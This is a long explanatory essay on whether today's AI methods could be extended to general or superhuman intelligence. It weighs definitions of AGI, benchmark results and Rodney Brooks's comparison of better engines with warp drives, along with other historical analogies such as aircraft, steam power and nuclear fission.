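# Whether Current AI Algorithms Can Be Extrapolated to General or Superhuman Intelligence

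## What is being extrapolated, and to what?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Superhuman intelligence means ability well beyond the best humans across most mental tasks. Researchers disagree about whether today's AI methods lead to either. Believers point out that performance has risen with computing power for more than a decade, and they expect the rise to continue. Sceptics reply that steady gains need not lead to either kind of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the comparison in 2015 that better engines do not lead to a warp drive.

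The starting point and the end point of this extrapolation are both vague. "Current algorithms" can mean a fixed recipe or a research programme that changes every year. "General intelligence" has many definitions, and the same model can meet some of them and fail others.

### How developers make and run a current model

The basic object is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody writes the network's knowledge into them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges while deeper layers combine edges into faces. Most language models use the transformer, a design that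 Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism picks out the earlier words that matter most for the current word.

Gradient descent sets the weights. It needs a number for how wrong the network is, the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, often a fragment of a word), and its loss on that word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. With natural logarithms, a p of one half costs 0.69 and a p of one hundredth costs 4.6. Calculus then shows, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, and the training program moves the weight a small step the other way:

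w(new) = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, for weeks or months. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, as the Axios reporter Ina Fried (2026) wrote in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

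The next stage is post-training. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores came mainly from human preferences at first, but increasingly they come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the AI news site Transformer credits reinforcement learning with automatic checks for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It adds that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining.

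A model's weights stay fixed after training, but developers can still get better answers by using more computation. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Surrounding software passes the model's output to a web browser or a command line and feeds the result back. An agent can keep notes and reread them later, but its work doesn't change the weights unless developers train it again.

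### The same recipe, or the same kind of research?

Read strictly, the claim that current methods will reach general intelligence means that the same methods will get there with more computation and data. A broader reading also allows for the kind of improvements to those methods that researchers make every year.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning shows how much the two readings differ. In early 2023 the standard recipe was pretraining followed by fairly light training on human preferences. Training on long chains of reasoning with checkable answers came later. On the strict reading this was a new method, because the signal came from a checker instead of human text and the model learned from its own attempts. A 2023 forecast based only on a curve of pretraining loss did not account for it. On the broad reading it was an ordinary extension, because the network and gradient descent stayed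 the same and reinforcement learning was already decades old.

How one classifies that step determines who was right about the years since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data. Someone who said in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough and someone who said that AI would keep improving can both claim to have been right.

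Much of the public argument follows this pattern. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). The word "just" limits his claim to the strict reading, in which scaling alone is enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and Transformer reports that he gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. These two statements are compatible, though LeCun and Hassabis disagree about a good deal else.

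The broad reading needs a limit, or any success would confirm it. A reasonable limit is to require the main stages of current methods: a neural network is trained by gradient descent, first to predict data and then by reinforcement learning, and is run with extra computation and tools. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, has raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to skip the first stage and have a system learn from its own experience, without human data. If that company built a general intelligence, the result would not count as an extension of current methods, even if its components were familiar. Neither reading covers well the case in which current models help to discover a different method that then produces general intelligence, because current methods would have led to it without being extended into it.

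### What would count as general intelligence?

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson posted that AI had passed a common-sense notion of AGI. LeCun replied that "the G in AGI is nonsense", objecting to the term rather than denying Wilson's claim.

LeCun had given the reasoning in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper he co-wrote (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors argue that evolution made people specialists in what survival required, and that people mistake this for generality because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best human chess player ever but is good only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily. Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence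 with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They are right about all possible problems, but the dispute over current methods concerns a much smaller set, the things people do or could learn to do. Evolution did not prepare Carlsen for chess, but he learned it. Whether machines can acquire that ability to learn unfamiliar tasks is a real question, whatever the ability is called. The paper proposes replacing AGI with the goal of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they cannot. This goal is harder to reach than the one Wilson said AI had passed, so LeCun can reject the word "general" and still hold that AI has not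 yet reached the goal worth having.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by two choices: whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and which tasks count. The best-known definition, in OpenAI's Charter, requires a system to do the tasks. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and doesn't mention work or autonomy. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Brockman could hardly have cited a measurement,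 because the Charter's definition has no agreed list of work or way of scoring it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It follows a standard psychological model in dividing mental ability into ten areas, weights each at 10%, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Physical skills and economic value do not count. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the web page of Hendrycks and colleagues showed no model newer than GPT-5, so Astra has no score on this scale.

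A system's overall score depends on how its results are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a general system must be adequate in every area, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. The plain average of GPT-5's ten results is 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one result is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody has established that items adapted from human tests measure the same property in a machine.

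*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), by four academics at the University of California San Diego, also takes humans as the standard but reaches the opposite verdict. It concludes that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too. Erika Johnson's summary of the argument for the university lists three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, then revolutionary discovery. Models meet the first two, and hardly any human meets the third, so it cannot be a requirement. This "yes" differs from the 57% partly because Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the marks for lasting learning, which neither of the first two tiers tests.

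François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Prior knowledge and practice count against the score, so a model that needed most of the internet to become competent rates lower than its results alone would suggest. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the model Astra invented its own notation in unfamiliar environments and was more efficient than the median human, but discarded the notation afterwards and carried nothing over to the next task.

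Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system on ten faculties and comparing its score on each with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. It gives no verdict yet, and it reports large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition.

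A model that met the lower thresholds for AGI but not the higher ones would cause this same disagreement about whether AGI has arrived. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that AGI has not arrived, although Huxiu argues that it does because a true AGI would end the argument.

Some of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of performance as one thing. The science journalist George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, as summarised in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), puts performance and generality on separate axes. For judging an extrapolation, the most useful definition of general intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can.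 This definition excludes the infinite space of problems that troubles LeCun but includes the ability to learn, which an exam can miss.

### Three inferences

Getting from today's results to that end point takes three separate inferences.

One extrapolation is from performance to competence. A score records what a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions, while competence is the underlying ability that would let it do related, untested tasks. A score overstates competence if the answers were in the model's training data. Scores also depend on test conditions. Huxiu reports that scores on the same set of questions differed by as much as 37 percentage points depending on the interface. The length of task that Astra completed alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%.

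Another extrapolation is that AI performance will keep improving because it has improved so far. Whether this holds depends on which measure of performance one picks, and on whether there is enough data, energy and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030.

Predicting general intelligence from current progress means extrapolating from some domains to all of them. Machines can check whether an answer is right in domains such as mathematics and code, but much professional and everyday work has no such check. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a deeper difficulty. Plotting the growth of intelligence on a curve requires ranking minds on a single scale, and a system that far exceeds people at some things but falls short at others may have no definite place on that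 scale.

Some of these inferences can hold while others fail, as happened with chess programs. They improved for decades, kept improving after they surpassed the world champion, and had real skill at chess, but none of this made them able to do anything else. Anyone who expects current methods to extend to general intelligence needs all three inferences to hold, so a sceptic needs only one to fail. The sceptic still has to say which one, because evidence about one may not bear on the others. For example, a model's new mathematical proof is good evidence that it does more than repeat its training data, but very weak evidence about whether it could manage a business.

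By December 2026 the strongest models could write complex software, produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and work for days on projects that cross several occupations. According to OpenAI, Astra could lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return from a wage statement. OpenAI also judged that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The models still did not learn lasting lessons from their work as an employee does, and they needed vastly more data than a person to learn a given skill. Driverless cars ran on separate systems that had accumulated hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. Performance remained uneven, and was weakest on open-ended tasks with no clear right answer. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself fell behind on the rent, granted leave indiscriminately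 and, by Huxiu's account, lost $62,000 in four months.

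## What does the comparison of better engines with warp drives claim?

The comparison comes at the end of Brooks's *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, which had asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory for ten years. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had recently made machines much better at recognising speech and images, and some people feared that AI would conquer humans or make them irrelevant. Brooks thought those fears came from a mistake in reasoning.

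### How Brooks argues

Brooks begins by calling "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that people pack many meanings into. People use the same word for a machine's performance in one demonstration and for the much wider competence of a person who could do the same thing.

One performance by a person is a fairly reliable sign of what else that person can do. Someone who can label a photograph of a baby can also point to the baby, notice if something is wrong with it and pick it up. Brooks holds that observers make the same inference about machines, where it fails. He later told Scientific American, in a remark that MIT News reproduced, that people who see one performance by an AI system or robot mistakenly credit it with "the same general competence as a human".

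Brooks's first example is chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of laptop programs had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. He still considered them far from human competence at chess. They searched through possible continuations by brute force and scored the resulting positions, and the only explanation available for a move was that it left the opponent with worse options. A human player can explain why a type of move is good and teach it to someone else, whereas a learner could only practice against a 2015 program.

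The other example is a network that correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. The network could give each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, but it could not mark out where the baby was. It might have learned to detect patches that look like eyes and feet without learning how eyes and feet are arranged on a body, so it could have labelled a jumble of baby parts "baby" too. It was also no use to a robot that had to pick the baby up, hold a bottle for it or change its diaper.

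Brooks concludes that people who fear runaway AI are making "category errors in fungibility of capabilities". Fungible things, such as banknotes, can replace one another. These people treat progress in one capability as if it were progress in another, which Brooks compares to seeing more efficient engines and deciding that warp drives are "just around the corner".

The chess example supports this conclusion more strongly than the deep learning example. Brooks claims that better brute-force chess play brings nobody any closer to competence, but he is much more cautious about deep learning. Researchers were already trying to add attention and consistent spatial structure to the networks, and he wrote that nobody knew how hard this would be, how long it would take or whether the approach would reach a dead end.

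Deep learning is an update of backpropagation, a thirty-year-old procedure for working out how each weight in a network should change. Many researchers were sure during those decades that backpropagation had no future. Brooks conceded that they "were wrong," but added that it would have been no surprise if they had been right. By contrast, a physicist does not need thirty years of research to find out whether a petrol engine will turn into a warp drive. For deep learning, the comparison therefore implies more certainty than the argument leading up to it.

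### What better engines can achieve

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, ignites it with a spark and lets the hot gas push a piston. Its thermal efficiency, η, is the share of the fuel's heat that becomes work. MIT's *The Internal combustion engine (Otto Cycle)* derives the value for an idealised engine in a few steps. Let T₁ and T₂ be the temperatures of the gas before and after compression, and T₃ and T₄ its temperatures before and after the power stroke. The heat that goes in is proportional to T₃ − T₂, and the heat lost through the exhaust is proportional to T₄ − T₁, so

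η = 1 − (T₄ − T₁)/(T₃ − T₂)

No heat enters or leaves while the ideal gas is being squeezed or is expanding. Under that condition the temperature multiplied by V^(γ−1) stays constant, where V is the volume and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. If r is the compression ratio (the largest volume divided by the smallest), then T₁ is T₂ divided by r^(γ−1), and T₄ is T₃ divided by the same number. The temperatures cancel:

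η = 1 − r^(1−γ)

A compression ratio of 10 gives an efficiency of about 60%, 20 gives about 70%, and 40 gives about 77%. Each doubling removes roughly a quarter of the remaining waste, so efficiency approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Real engines are less efficient than the formula allows. Compression heats the mixture, and past a certain point some of it ignites by itself instead of from the spark, which causes knocking. Lecture notes from Purdue University give 8 to 10 as typical compression ratios and 30–35% as typical efficiencies. The hybrid engine described in *Horse Powertrain reveals new H12 Concept hybrid engine* (Lye, 2026) has a ratio of 17 and an efficiency of 44.2%, while the formula allows about 68%. Nikkei's Chinese site reports in *不止电动车，中国发动机也在猛追日本* (日经中文网, 2026) that the Chinese carmaker Chery announced an efficiency of 48.57% for an engine it was developing and called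 it the highest in the world. An engine with 100% efficiency would get only about twice as much work from a litre of fuel as Chery's.

Efficiency is also the wrong quantity to compare with a warp drive's speed, because it is a ratio without units. A more efficient engine delivers more power from the same flow of fuel and air, which can make a car faster. But the formula for that power contains the same factor, 1 − r^(1−γ), so the power levels off in the same way. Even unlimited power could not bring an object with mass up to the speed of light.

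### What a warp drive would need

A warp drive would get around that limit without pushing the ship at all. Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, started from a feature of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Nothing can overtake light in its own neighbourhood, but space itself can expand or contract at any rate. A ship could therefore sit in a small bubble while space contracted ahead of it and expanded behind it. With the speed of light set to 1, Alcubierre described the bubble by this rule for intervals in space and time:

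ds² = −dt² + (dx − v·f·dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here v is the speed of the bubble along the x axis, and f is a function equal to 1 at the ship and close to 0 far away. Where f is 0, the rule is that of flat space. At the ship, f is 1 and dx equals v·dt, so the bracket is zero and only −dt² remains. The ship's clock therefore runs at the same rate as clocks at home, however large v is. If the bubble accelerates at a rate a for half of a distance D and decelerates at the same rate for the other half, the trip takes about 2√(D/a), and the geometry sets no limit on a.

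The difficulty is the matter that would bend space in this way. Alcubierre calculated its energy density as

−(1/8π) · (v²ρ²/4r²) · (df/dr)²

where r is now the distance from the ship and ρ the distance from its line of travel. Everything after the minus sign is a square or a ratio of squares, so the energy density is negative wherever it is not zero. Ordinary matter has positive energy. Because v appears only as a square, even a slow bubble would need negative energy. Alcubierre left the possibility open because quantum theory permits negative energy densities in special circumstances, such as the Casimir effect, a force between metal plates placed very close together.

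Physicists have since greatly reduced the negative mass a warp drive would need, but they have also found other problems. According to *The Warp Drive* (2025), a modified design needs negative mass equal to only a few suns, which is still nowhere near practical. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) recounts earlier findings that a crew could not create or control a faster-than-light bubble on demand, and that radiation building up at its edge would probably destroy it. The paper also lists 37 errors in the warp-drive literature, several in recent papers that claimed warp drives could work with positive energy, and concludes that negative energy is not the most basic problem.

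Physicists have no workable design for a warp drive, but they also have no general proof that one is impossible. Barzegar and his co-authors deliberately left quantum theory out of their analysis. The theorems showing that warp drives require negative energy also depend on assumptions about what counts as a warp drive, and *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes* (2026) mentions a proposal, using thin membranes of unlimited extent, that doesn't meet some of those assumptions.

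### Does AI fail for the same reasons?

Extrapolating from better engines to warp drives fails for three separate reasons. A warp drive needs something other than efficiency, efficiency has a ceiling, and a warp drive may be impossible. Any one of these would be enough to invalidate the extrapolation. Much of the comparison's force comes from combining all three, which makes the mistake look ridiculous. An AI forecast could share one of these faults or none, and we can't tell which from the engine example.

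The claim that general intelligence is physically impossible is the easiest to rule out, because human brains have it. Brains don't prove that superhuman intelligence is possible, but they have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and there is no known reason why those limits should mark the maximum. Machines are already far better than people in particular fields, including chess. However, the brain doesn't show that current methods can produce general or superhuman intelligence. Brooks remarked that backpropagation was known not to be what happens inside people's heads. People also learn to speak without reading most of the internet.

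Whether AI has a relevant ceiling is harder to say. Test scores stop at 100%, but this is a limit of the test, and researchers can write a harder one. Pretraining loss has a more serious limit, since it cannot fall to zero when some of what people write is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. An engineer can calculate that an engine at its ceiling would be a very efficient engine, but nobody can yet calculate what a language model at the lowest possible loss could do. Reinforcement learning need not stop at the level of human examples, because a system can keep improving its score after it has passed the best people, as chess programs did.

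The remaining question is whether developers are improving the right quantity. We can answer this for engines using physics, but no accepted equation connects a lower loss or a higher reward to general competence, so for AI we need evidence. People who use the engine comparison to show that AI is on the wrong path are assuming the answer, and so are people who treat each better score as a step towards general intelligence.

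### The abilities that Brooks found missing

Brooks was more specific than most critics. He named particular abilities that image labellers and chess programs lacked, so readers can check whether later systems have them.

Meta's *SAM 3* is an image model that takes a short phrase and marks every matching object in a picture. Carion and colleagues explain in *SAM 3* that the model gives each object a separate identity and a mask, which marks the pixels the object covers. Given the phrase "baby", it can therefore detect that a picture contains a baby and also separate two babies sitting side by side. This is close to what Brooks said the networks of 2015 could not do. People are still better at the task, and Meta puts the model at 75–80% of human performance on Meta's own benchmark for it.

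Progress on relating the parts of a body is less direct. The Decoder reported that Meta also released SAM 3D, a set of tools that reconstruct objects and human poses in 3D from a single image. Reconstructing a pose means placing limbs in a possible arrangement, so such a system must represent some of the constraints Brooks had in mind. His collage tests something different, because software that always fits a plausible body to a picture might do so even when the limbs are scattered, whereas a person would immediately see that something was wrong.

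Three-dimensional reconstruction also gives a robot part of what it needs to reach for a baby, but it also needs touch, control of force, and a quick response when the baby moves. At 70, Brooks argued that general-purpose humanoids would not be coming into homes soon and were not safe enough to be around people, Deccan Herald reported. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers only humanoid robots. Still, the ability to outline a baby in a photograph does not show that a system can be trusted to feed one.

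Chess has changed more than any of Brooks's other cases, and his description of chess programs as brute-force searchers is out of date. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that Leela, a neural network for chess, plays at close to superhuman level without searching ahead. Leela doesn't explain its moves, so they connected it to a small language model that wrote fluent English but knew little chess. They trained the connection on questions about the board, starting with where the pieces stood and ending with which pieces would attack which several moves later. The combined model then explained the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, merged these explanations into one for the current position, and learned to produce the merged explanation directly.

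After seven rounds of this, the rating of the model, called QUEEN, had risen from 1782 to 2697, just below the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in online blitz chess. Two much larger general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 2071 and 2201. QUEEN outputs its move, the line of play it expects and a prose explanation of why the alternatives are worse. This explains much more than a program can by only pointing to a better branch of its search tree.

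It is unclear whether the explanations are good. Bhaskar and colleagues used language models to grade their coherence, and such judges can be badly wrong about chess. In one example from *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary with errors in two of its three main claims. Hebbar and colleagues instead broke each commentary into small claims and had a model check them with a chess engine and other tools.

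In one test, general-purpose models had to explain a chess move to a club player as an instructor would, which is almost exactly the ability that Brooks said was missing. Without tools, 22% of GPT-5.4's checkable statements were wrong, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Access to a chess engine cut GPT-5.4's error rate to 9.2%. But the best result covered only 58% of the ideas that human experts had thought worth mentioning. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current error rates may be lower.

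A related weakness appears in commentary on whole games. One system in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) could describe a chess game but was poor at identifying what was interesting about it. It focused mostly on moves that shifted a chess engine's numerical evaluation, even by the 0.1 to 0.3 that human commentators ignore, and it missed sacrifices and quiet winning moves that barely changed the evaluation.

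Brooks's claim that chess programs cannot teach has also weakened. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses ideas that do not appear in human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted some of these ideas from its network and showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them, along with parts of the program's search. All four then did better than they had before studying the positions. Four people is a small sample, and the researchers, not AlphaZero, chose the lessons. The grandmasters also had to work out the general idea from examples, much as Brooks had described. But the network did contain something that strong players could learn, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that superhuman play brings nobody closer to competence.

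Getting from labelling to outlining took more than better labelling. Meta built a training set with four million different concept labels, in which AI systems proposed annotations and people checked them. Similarly, QUEEN's two components could already play chess and write prose, but neither could explain a move well until researchers trained the link between them. Brooks was right that one capability does not simply convert into another. But the extra work was ordinary research on neural networks trained by gradient descent, and most of it took about a decade. On the broad reading of "current methods", this work extends what existed in 2015, whereas no comparable series of improvements leads from a petrol engine even part of the way to a warp drive.

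## What do the other analogies add, and can any analogy settle the matter?

Brooks's comparison of engines with warp drives rests on an objection about half a century older than his essay. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers assumed an early success was the first step towards a goal they would be able to reach. He called this the first-step fallacy. Critics have since illustrated it with monkeys, aeroplanes and steam engines, while people who expect general intelligence sooner have answered with the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb.

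### Climbing trees to reach the Moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, took up Bar-Hillel's term. Dreyfus (2012) explained in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that anyone who talks of a first step has already assumed that a successful last step exists. Someone who climbs a hill has no reason to think he will reach the sky if he keeps going. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing.

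The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists this first among four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions about AI. She wrote that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the whole field has moved closer to general AI. Admirers hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM described Watson as a first step into a new era of computing. Others called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, a step toward general intelligence.

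Those three claims turned out differently. Neither Deep Blue nor Watson became the basis of more general systems. GPT-3 belongs to the same line of models as GPT-6 Astra, so people who expected later models in that line to be much more general were right. But they needed a reason to think that GPT-3 differed from Deep Blue in this respect, and impressive performance could not be that reason, because Deep Blue had also performed impressively.

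The first-step fallacy is therefore a flaw in reasoning, and pointing it out doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true. The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the Moon seems to prove more because everyone knows roughly how high trees grow and how far away the Moon is, but nobody has measured the corresponding distance for AI. Dreyfus suggested that the obstacle was common sense, and he went as far as to say that there was no reason to think AI possible at all.

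Some of Dreyfus's more specific objections held up poorly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, was hardly neutral, but robots now play table tennis against people. A sceptic can safely argue that a first step does not guarantee success, but claiming that success is impossible requires knowing what would prevent it.

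### Aeroplanes and the gravity well

Brooks tried to supply more of the missing detail in December 2020 with *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, which compares AI research from 1956 onwards to the balloons, kites and gliders that got people into the air. In this analogy, deep learning is the engine with enough power for its weight to make powered flight possible. He expected the resulting AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes did, and to improve a great deal, as they have since 1910.

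Human-level intelligence, however, "lies on the Moon" in this analogy. A century of improvements to aeroplanes would not get anyone there, because the trip takes a rocket, which works on different principles. Brooks added that we do not know how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how hard it is to escape the planet. He wrote that on a planet with Earth's density but twice its diameter, today's chemical rockets probably could not even reach orbit.

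Brooks gave no figures for the rockets, but they are easy to work out. A planet's mass M grows with the cube of its radius R if its density ρ stays the same. The speed of a low orbit is √(GM/R), where G is the gravitational constant, and this becomes

v = R · √(4πGρ/3)

so the speed grows in direct proportion to the diameter. A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust backwards, and it has to carry the fuel it will burn later. The rocket equation gives the cost:

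m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/u)

Here m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel, m₁ is its mass without fuel, Δv is the speed it has to gain, and u is its exhaust speed. A good hydrogen engine has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. Reaching orbit from Earth takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the whole 9.4 km/s scales with the planet's diameter, the results are as follows.

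| Planet's diameter | Speed needed | Mass with fuel ÷ mass without | Share of launch mass that is not fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Earth's | 4.7 km/s | 2.9 | 34% |
| Earth's | 9.4 km/s | 8.5 | 12% |
| Twice Earth's | 18.8 km/s | 72 | 1.4% |
| Four times Earth's | 37.6 km/s | over 5,000 | 0.02% |

Each doubling of the diameter squares the mass ratio. The last column has to cover the tanks, engines and cargo. Real rockets drop empty tanks as they climb, which helps, but their launch mass still grows exponentially with the speed they need. An engineer who knew everything about engines but nothing about the planet's size could not tell whether a rocket would need to be large but buildable or too large to build.

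Brooks rightly inferred from this that nobody can estimate how hard human-level intelligence is to achieve before understanding what it requires. He pointed out that two hundred years ago, no one could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon. But if we don't know how hard a problem is, it could be easier than we think as well as harder. On a planet half as wide as Earth, for example, over a third of the rocket could be something other than fuel. Brooks nevertheless concluded that human-level intelligence would be out of reach "for a long, long time", which doesn't follow from not knowing how hard it is.

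He was even more certain about the method: "we surely know that we are not going to fly there on winged aircraft". We do know this about real aircraft, because wings need air to push against and there is none on the way to the Moon. The essay doesn't identify anything neural networks need that would run out before they reach human-level intelligence.

### Steam power after 200 years of success

By November 2026 Brooks had changed both the analogy and the claim. *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) traces the history of steam power from 1712, when steam engines started to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a separate condenser made them efficient enough to run factories. Steamships were crossing oceans at a profit from about 1838, and the steam turbine of 1884 made it possible to generate electricity in one place and use it in another. Steam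 then lost to petrol in cars, and it was the wrong technology for aeroplanes. It had repeatedly transformed the world for about two hundred years, but it was no longer the best answer to new problems.

Brooks argues that neural networks and reinforcement learning could "run out of steam" too, but he no longer says when or where: "How far can they go? We do not know." This is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2020. The later essay is about whether these methods will keep driving progress in general, so he may still believe that they will not reach human-level intelligence, but the history of steam is not evidence for that belief.

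Brooks writes that new technologies have eventually replaced all past ones, but an old technology can still reach a particular goal before it is replaced. Petrol engines beat steam engines in aircraft because they were lighter, yet the Besler brothers flew a steam-powered biplane in California in 1933. Current methods could likewise produce a general intelligence and later go out of use. The history also depends on what counts as one technology. A steam turbine has blades spun by a jet of steam instead of a piston. If it counts as a new technology, the piston engine had already reached its limit by 1884, but if it counts as a continuation of the old one, steam is still producing much of the world's electricity.

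The practical half of Brooks's argument is stronger. He says new methods take decades to mature, so people should work on successors while the current method is still succeeding. His best evidence is neural networks. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he counts about sixty years of research between the artificial neurons of 1960 and today's language models. Researchers wrongly dismissed neural networks more than once in that time, which is a reason for caution about dismissing them again.

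### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers

People who think that general intelligence may be close usually cite cases in which experts were too pessimistic. In a talk in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the talk in The Times. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he was at a London street corner on 12 September when he thought of a way to do it, and the first working nuclear chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942.

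The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses this story in his book *Human Compatible*. According to Human Journey's summary of the book, he argues that sudden breakthroughs are unpredictable, so it is unsafe to assume that general AI is impossible or very far off.

The physics supports Russell on timing but is weaker evidence for extrapolating from current methods. Rutherford was talking about splitting nuclei by firing accelerated protons at them. Each split needed another proton, most protons missed, and the machine used far more energy than the splits released. He was right that this was a hopeless way to make energy. In Szilard's scheme, a nucleus would absorb one neutron and release two, those two would lead to four, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons. This is a different process, and no improvement in accelerators would have turned proton bombardment into it.

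Szilard did not have a working method in 1933 either. A fellow physicist recalled for Web of Stories that Szilard first tried beryllium, which did not work, and that the idea became practical only after scientists discovered that uranium nuclei split. So Rutherford's error was to conclude from the failure of one method that all methods would fail. Brooks could have used the story in his 2020 essay as easily as Russell does, because the goal was reachable but the existing machines were the wrong ones.

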